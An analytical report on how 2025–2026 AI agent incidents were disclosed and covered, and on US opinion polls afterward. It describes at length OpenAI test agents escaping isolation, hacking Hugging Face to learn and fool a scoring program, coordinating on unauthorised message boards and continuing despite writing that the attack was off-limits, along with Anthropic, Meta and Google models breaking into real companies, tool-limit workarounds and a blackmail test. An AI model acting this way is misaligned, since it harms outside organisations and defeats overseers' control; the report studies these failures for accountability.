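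Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added less serious cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. It had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

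These incidents support the defenders' general claim that agents can cross their intended limits outside a fictional scenario. They also weaken any suggestion that misbehaviour in a test is harmless by definition, because several of the tests reached real organisations. They give much less support to the specific claim about blackmail. The October cases look like shortcuts to finishing a task, and none of the four categories involves a model threatening a person or trying to avoid replacement. Anyone who concluded from the 2025 headlines that the main danger was an AI trying to preserve itself would have been looking for the wrong kind of failure.

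### What a company risks by publishing

Anthropic ran the blackmail test on its own model and got bad headlines because it chose to publish the result. Nolan's first article noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing safety reports on their latest models. A reader who judged companies by the number of alarming stories that month would have ranked Anthropic below rivals that had disclosed less. That ranking would have been misleading, since Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4 in the June study.

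Goldman (2025) wrote in the title of a Fortune column that when an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know and to understand what the misbehaviour means. If coverage penalises the companies that look hardest for faults, others have a reason to run fewer tests or keep the results to themselves.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a disclosure like this can lower trust in a company's ability while raising trust in its integrity. Regulators have particular reason to value integrity, as California's suspension of Cruise showed. But someone who sees only a headline about blackmail may never learn that the company reported the result itself.

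Publishing bad news is strongest as evidence of a company's honesty when the company stands to lose by it, but Anthropic stood to gain as well as lose. CBS News' *Anthropic* describes the company as having "centered its brand around AI safety and transparency", so openness about faults is part of that brand. A frightening result can also make a product look powerful. Axios opened its report by saying that the model was drawing attention for its scheming as well as its coding skills.

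The system card also contained findings that were harder for Anthropic to benefit from. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an outside testing group, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version deceived more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing it, advice that Anthropic published. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, worked to correct this, and said that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and based its judgement on similar scenarios of its own, so readers had to trust the company on the question that mattered most to them, whether the problem had been fixed.

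The October 2026 report has a similar limitation. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it normally would, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but the public cannot check the claim of minimal impact without the missing details. The White House and the agencies concerned, which Anthropic says it informed, are better placed to check it.

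## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, whereas the victim in Anthropic's blackmail test was fictional. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet, but some agents got online anyway. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face's servers, took credentials (passwords and digital keys), and copied private data and code. The public learned this in stages over six weeks, and several early accounts were wrong or incomplete.

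### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face cut off the last of the intruders on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. The disclosure described how an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, taking many thousands of separate actions over a weekend. By then the company had closed the flaws that let the agents in and reported the matter to law enforcement.

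Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. It also complained that safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, because they couldn't distinguish a defender's requests from a hacker's.

Anyone who read this would probably have pictured criminals. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, contrasted the attack with earlier ones in which people had used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails. The contrast was accurate, but neither Axios nor its readers knew whose agents had carried out the attack. Both of Hugging Face's suggestions proved wrong. One of the models existed only inside OpenAI, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial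 model whose filters OpenAI itself had turned off for the test.

OpenAI did not initially know that its own agents were responsible either. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail in a blog post reconstructing the events (Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

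### OpenAI's first account

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said its findings were preliminary.

The phrase "pre-release model" suggested that the model would soon be on sale. A week later OpenAI added that it was a research prototype never meant for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the August report, however, another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI said that this model differed from Astra in its later training. The July update was still correct, because it concerned only Hugging Face, but readers might have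 assumed it covered more of the behaviour of OpenAI's forthcoming models than it did.

OpenAI also wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its internal alert came six days after the attack ended, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to connect the alert to the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

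The first statement named only Hugging Face as a victim. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, the company revealed that agents had been communicating through unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

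Where information was missing, the press sometimes guessed at what the agents understood. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, under the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Four weeks later, investigators who had read the agents' written reasoning reported the opposite.

### The reports of 26 August

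Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the outside investigators' to 91 (Fortune, 2026). The investigators came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

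The attackers were more than half of the agents on the board, but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in these tests. Neither figure alone gives a fair picture. Agents that never found the board had no attack to join, so their absence isn't evidence that they would have held back. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in.

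The investigators also revised the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the work. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

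As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it already had.

To study motive, Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most showed some interest in both, so OpenAI's statement in July that the models were seeking solutions was incomplete rather than false. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

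The evidence that agents recognised a limit is more direct, because some of them wrote that they did. One noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server and not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

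The most revealing part of OpenAI's own report was how its staff responded to earlier incidents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

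Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The facts it disclosed are credible because it had little reason to invent anything so unflattering to itself, but it is harder to judge whether the list is complete.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and "accidental"

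Most of the coverage appeared before the August findings. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reported that OpenAI had said two of its agents "went rogue". OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not contain the word "rogue" or give a number of agents. Two models were involved, but each agent is a separate run of a model, and hundreds of agents took part.

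The findings support calling the agents "rogue" if the word means breaking the limits of a task after recognising them, but not if it suggests hostility to people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account of the break-in, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risks, but it carried on investigating with stolen credentials. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans.

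Many of the agents shared discoveries that did not help their own scores, and some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. The milder description, that they were only trying to finish their tasks, is therefore also incomplete. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which may explain much of this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues report that a researcher suggested this explanation, but they had no mandate to investigate it.

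"Escaped" is accurate in that agents exploited an unknown flaw to get around controls that should have kept them offline. The word can also suggest that nobody could stop them, but OpenAI could still turn them off once it noticed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. OpenAI halted the remaining ExploitGym tests after the alert of 19 July.

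Willison called the incident an "accidental attack". OpenAI never intended its agents to touch Hugging Face, so the phrase is accurate about the company, but it is misleading about agents that wrote that the attack was off-limits and joined anyway. The warnings since May also make OpenAI's accident less excusable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions more drily, as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Readers who didn't know the jargon could miss how serious the actions were.

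A plain description would serve readers better than any of these labels: hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company while trying to cheat on a test, and many of them had written that this was outside their task.

### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues wrote their own conclusions, but OpenAI set most of the conditions. It chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The team had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the missed warnings.

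OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It removed details of how the internal model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also made some changes after OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone. They stood by their findings, but admitted that the risk of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text.

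The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. They needed the models because there were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the reading. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack.

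Several facts make the report more credible. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited it back twice, for six days in total, and provided much more data after the team complained of gaps. To check for missing records, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A company trying to hide the agents' conduct would be very unlikely to share that much.

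The Decoder reported that METR had outlined a fuller inquiry, which would trace misbehaviour back to a model's training and examine whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. The federal board that investigated the Tempe crash did not need Uber's permission to choose its questions or publish its answers. The investigators were also not neutral about the stakes. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the week of the attack, but little evidence of how well OpenAI had supervised them or whether it has fixed the problem.

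### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped the tests the same day. It had identified its three break-ins by 24 July and disclosed them on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found the break-ins in six of them. The two victims Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

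Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. Claude had therefore not broken through a barrier to get online, and it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. For these reasons, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

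That is a fair description of how Claude got online, but a less fair one of what it did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only a newer test model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

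Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that human error led to Anthropic's cases and that the two companies' incidents were not equally serious. Good Morning America reported that Anthropic's models "had escaped, the company said", although Anthropic had written that Claude never deliberately tried to escape. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* instead understated one of Anthropic's three cases. It reported that the model had chosen not to pursue an attack, but by Anthropic's account the model had already broken into a company's application before it stopped.

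Meta's case, by contrast, became public through a report in the technology publication The Information. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had got into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident after that report, according to Fortune (2026).

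Many people would not have known that reporters had the story first. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) opened its 5 August story with what Meta had said, but distinguished Meta's and Anthropic's configuration errors from OpenAI's case. In the NPR interview *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Meta blamed Irregular for leaving the internet connection open. It later explained that the model's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, a coincidence also behind the most serious of Anthropic's cases.

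Google's case became public around 19 September. Willison (2026) quoted a news report that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. The report says that Google "confirmed" the hacks, which suggests that journalists had the story before the company announced anything. Its headline called this the "First Known Breakout" by Google's AI. "Breakout" implies that there was a barrier, but Irregular's mistake had left none in the Anthropic and Meta cases.

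Of the four developers, Anthropic has the best claim to have volunteered its incidents, because nobody outside the company had detected them. OpenAI also came forward, one day after it connected its agents to the break-in, but by then Hugging Face had evidence that included an OpenAI server's address and would probably have worked out the rest. Meta spoke after a leak, and Google apparently did too. Either might have been preparing an announcement, so the order of events doesn't prove that they meant to stay silent. The order still matters to anyone judging a company's integrity, and Fortune obscured it by describing all the cases as a string of admissions.

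### More failures or more looking

Such incidents began before the summer, but the public heard of them at four leading developers within about two months, which could give the impression that AI agents had suddenly started breaking into companies. Anthropic's earliest cases were in April and Google's in May, and OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages in May. In July Hugging Face caught one attack, which led Anthropic to go back through its records, and reporters began to ask about other companies.

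Anthropic and Meta both traced their incidents to Irregular's mistake over internet access, and Google's happened in a test that Irregular ran. One contractor's error can therefore look in the news like a failing of several companies' models.

Closer scrutiny does not explain all of the reports, since Hugging Face detected its intruders from what they were doing to its systems, before anyone had started a review. Models' growing ability may also have contributed, because an open internet connection does little harm if a model can't exploit what it finds there. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and the earliest incident it found dates from April 2026. That would fit a rising danger, but Anthropic did not say how far back its review went or how many runs there were each month, so the rate of incidents can't be compared over time.

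Of the four companies, only Anthropic published the number of runs it had searched. It found six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In those tests Claude was told to attack something and lacked its usual safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to how an assistant answering email would behave, but it helps in judging companies that report no incidents. If another developer's models failed at the same rate and it checked 10,000 runs, it would have about a 65% chance of finding no incidents, and a higher chance if failures come in clusters, as four of Anthropic's six did. A report of no incidents therefore means little unless the company also says how many runs it checked.

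## What opinion polls showed before and after the 2026 incidents

Americans had become warier of AI well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Polls from the following months show no large change that anyone can trace to the break-in. Opinion shifted slightly against AI in one poll series between August and September, and shifted in its favour in another between September and October.

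Poll answers depend heavily on wording, so the best evidence comes from pollsters who repeat the same question. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a series that began in 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey run with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats questions from April 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey already under way when news of the break-in came out.

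Two polling series have more than one result from after July. Reuters runs one with the pollster Ipsos, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports its results. The other, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, appears in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). It measures net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view of AI minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

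| Pollster | Answer measured | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Latest fieldwork and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% | Same survey |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults |
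| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% | 2026, US adults |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% | Same survey |
| Rutgers | Confident in AI to act in the public interest | About the same (late 2024) | 46% | 5 July–1 August 2026, 5,154 adults |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults |
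| Navigator Research | Net favourability of AI | −9 (September 2026) | +1 | 1–5 October 2026, US adults |

### A decline that began before July

Most of the change in Pew's series came years before the 2026 incidents. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by early August 2023. Every reading since has been between 50% and 52%, including the last one, taken about three weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

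Two of the widely told stories happened during that jump: Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot in February 2023 and the drone story that June. Millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months, and Pew's figures can't separate the effects of the stories from the effects of ChatGPT's spread. The blackmail headlines of May 2025 allow a cleaner comparison. Pew's next survey began on 9 June 2025, within weeks of those headlines (Pew Research Center, 2026). It found that 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% the previous August. The headlines may still have increased worry among people who were already more concerned than excited, but the survey wouldn't show this because Pew's question doesn't measure how concerned people are.

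Other measures did worsen before July 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose by 11 points in eleven months, more than twice the margin of error for a change between two polls of that size. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Gallup's article gives only the years of its surveys, so the decline it reports is not evidence about the summer's incidents. That decline was also partly a return to an earlier level, since 40% thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good.

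Young adults' views changed most. Among those under 30, Pew's measure of concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, while older groups had become more concerned mainly before 2024. Over the same two years, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a similar pattern among adults under 30, whose trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear for their jobs rose over the same period as young people's concern about AI, and Pew asked its questions before the break-ins came to light, but this doesn't prove that the fear turned them against AI.

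### Three points in September, ten in October

The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36% to 39% in September, its highest level since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The rise may be due to sampling error, the difference that arises by chance because each poll questions different people. If 1,277 people answered in each month, the standard error of the change, which is the typical size of such chance differences, is about 1.9 points, so the three-point rise is about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 12% of such pairs of polls.

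That calculation treats each poll as a simple random sample, but pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which usually increases the error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a "design effect" of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults, meaning the variance is 68% larger than in a simple random sample. If the same design effect applied to the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the increase would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Rounding adds further doubt, since the gap between the unrounded results could be anywhere from two to four points.

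Both polls came after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the break-in, so the August poll should already reflect any immediate effect of that news. An increase between August and September would fit better with later news, such as the 26 August reports on what the agents had done.

Navigator's ten-point improvement in net favourability is larger, but so is its sampling error, because each person who changes sides raises one share and lowers the other. With 1,000 people in each poll, ten points would be about 2.3 standard errors, or 1.8 with Annenberg's design effect. With 500 people in each, it would be about 1.7 before any weighting. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The summer's incidents could still have damaged opinion earlier, but any such damage had at least partly faded by early October.

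The Rutgers survey could provide a more direct test. It ran from 5 July to 1 August, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, so some people answered before the news and others after it. The published figures combine the two groups. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 43% took place on or after 21 July, and a ten-point fall in confidence among those people would have lowered the total by about four points. Confidence barely changed from late 2024, so a collapse is unlikely, but a smaller effect is still possible. Rutgers also used a nonprobability sample, meaning people were not selected at random, and adjusted it to match the population, which makes its sampling error harder to calculate.

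The Annenberg Public Policy Center says it asked the same core questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, so a third with the same wording could compare later opinion with a recent baseline from before most people knew what had happened.

Single polls from the autumn show a worried public, but they can't show whether opinion changed. In October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports a poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The gap between that 57% and the 39% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll is not evidence that opinion worsened sharply in a month, because almost everyone in the October poll chose a side, whereas about half of those in the September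 poll were unsure or did not answer.

AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in October. A poll by The Economist and YouGov had found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because different organisations ran the two polls, the lower October figure is poor evidence that concern about speed fell, but the May figure shows that this concern was already widespread before July.

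### Other news in the same months

The break-ins were reported alongside a great deal of other AI news. In September, leading AI companies called for slower development and more oversight, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. A researcher at Anthropic also resigned publicly that month over the danger to humanity. Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among the events that make people suspect a hidden risk. If the incidents helped to prompt the companies' calls, they could also have influenced opinion indirectly.

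People had also long worried about jobs. In a mid-May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. By June, half of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. People who say AI has a negative impact on society may well be thinking of jobs, and may never have heard of Hugging Face.

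Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, gave people another reason for hostility. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Opponents most often mentioned electricity costs and water use. By October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, according to ABC News. These objections concern effects on people living nearby, which would be the same even if every AI system followed its instructions.

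The approaching congressional midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about these issues, but AI seems to have been a low priority for most voters. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who have given an issue little thought may change their answers easily, which would help explain the swing in Navigator's results.

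### How the parties changed places

The total in the Rutgers survey held steady because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. The share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%.

From 2021, Pew found that Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats were. The gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's analysis. In April 2026, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 voters found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed AI unfavourably.

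After the incidents, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In ABC's October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society.

A likely reason the parties changed places is that Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in January 2025, backs fast development of AI. Many people take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already support. The incidents can't explain the change, because it was largely complete before July and supporters of both parties could read the same news.

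Republicans' views of AI did not consistently improve, however. Gallup found that their trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, although they remained the most trusting group. In Navigator's polls, their net favourability was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. If Republicans made up two-fifths of both autumn samples, their shift accounts for about six of the ten points by which overall favourability improved. Trump's meeting with AI executives on 29 September, two days before Navigator began its October poll, may have reassured some of them. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about that meeting and the executive order that followed it, so the meeting explains at most part of the change.

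### Using AI without trusting it

More people used AI even as opinion of it worsened. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to another Pew survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). In that survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts daily use at roughly one adult in four. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

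In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in eleven months, but the share who thought they could trust the information it gave most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%.

Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour explains much of the apparent contradiction. A person can ask a chatbot for a recipe, a summary or a list of hotels without believing everything it writes, especially if mistakes would do little harm and be easy to notice. Some people also have little choice. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults have jobs that require AI. In the same survey, 48% of daily users were worried about the technology, compared with 50% of all adults.

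People are much less willing to rely on AI without checking it. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, though 34% would let it assist with hiring. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a person, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a person. This caution may be reasonable, since a person and a machine may make different mistakes, but adding a less accurate reader does not always improve the result.

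Frequent use doesn't seem to teach people much about how AI systems work. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, but daily users correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents. If respondents had to mark every statement as accurate or inaccurate, they would have done as well by guessing. Using AI more will not necessarily help the public judge how far to trust it.

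### Companies, government and the systems themselves

Some observers think people distrust the companies and governments behind AI more than the systems. They compare this distrust with attitudes to genetically modified food and vaccines, where many people who refuse a product doubt the firms that sell it or the officials who approve it more than the science. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), which draws on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic, describes the makers as "even less trusted" in the rest of its title. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests.

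In Navigator's October poll, about 51% of people with an opinion of AI viewed it favourably. Among people with an opinion of each man, the figure was 39% for Elon Musk, 37% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, 34% for Mark Zuckerberg and about 33% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This fits the view that the makers are less popular than their products. But 65% of Americans did not know Altman and 83% did not know Amodei, so their figures come from an unusually attentive minority. Musk has long been famous for other reasons, and his rating was much better among Republicans than among Americans as a whole.

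The reversal between the parties is stronger evidence. Democrats and Republicans had access to the same AI systems, but confidence fell in one group and rose in the other. Who was governing and who supported the industry can explain this more easily than anything the systems did.

But people don't trust the systems very much either. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21% of Americans trusted AI's information most of the time, and dislike of executives is unlikely to be the only reason. The comparison with vaccines also fails because chatbot users often catch mistakes themselves, whereas vaccinated people can't see whether the vaccine prevented an illness. Quinnipiac's figure can't be compared with Gallup's 27% for businesses to determine which people trust less, because the questions and answer scales differ.

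Most Americans want more government control of AI, whereas people who refuse vaccines often want officials to interfere less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation. When Reuters and Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

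In March, Smith (2026) reported for NBC News in *Poll* that voters did not think Democrats or Republicans were handling AI policy well. In Navigator's October poll, 32% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more. The other 44% trusted neither or were unsure, more than twice the share who said so about immigration. In Fox News' April poll, by contrast, almost everyone chose a party, splitting 51% to 46%. Much of that support probably came from people without a firm view.

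Most people want the government to control AI companies but distrust the politicians who would do it. This distrust could last even through a long period without incidents, because it is partly about who is in charge.

### Opinion outside the United States

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States, so American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Local conditions probably matter a good deal, since people may judge AI differently in countries where they hope it will bring better services than in countries where they mainly expect it to take their jobs.

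Ipsos' annual survey on AI covered 32 countries in 2026. On average, 54% of people said products and services using AI had changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater effect in the next three to five (Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*). About half (49%) thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs. Ipsos observed that opinion was changing more slowly than the technology. An average across 32 countries can hide opposite trends, as the average across American parties did.

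These surveys do not compare opinion in the weeks before and after the break-in. The incidents could have had less effect outside the United States, because the companies responsible and much of the coverage were American. They could also have had more effect in countries where people had previously heard little bad news about AI. Pollsters would need to repeat the same questions there to find out.

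### What pollsters rarely ask

Almost none of these questions is about whether AI systems stay within their intended limits. Words like "harm", "concerned" and "favourable" can cover job losses, electricity bills and fake videos as well as disobedience. The older question about riding in a self-driving car is at least about relying on a particular kind of system.

The autumn polls came closer to measuring whether people trust AI to stay within its limits. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. Fewer saw a high risk to jobs (65%) or of human extinction (33%). Such hacking resembles what OpenAI's agents did, but respondents may also have been thinking of criminals who use AI as a tool, which concerned 75% of people in Navigator's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most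 Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. That question separates the system's behaviour from a criminal's, but it covers only harm, and an agent can break a rule without hurting anyone.

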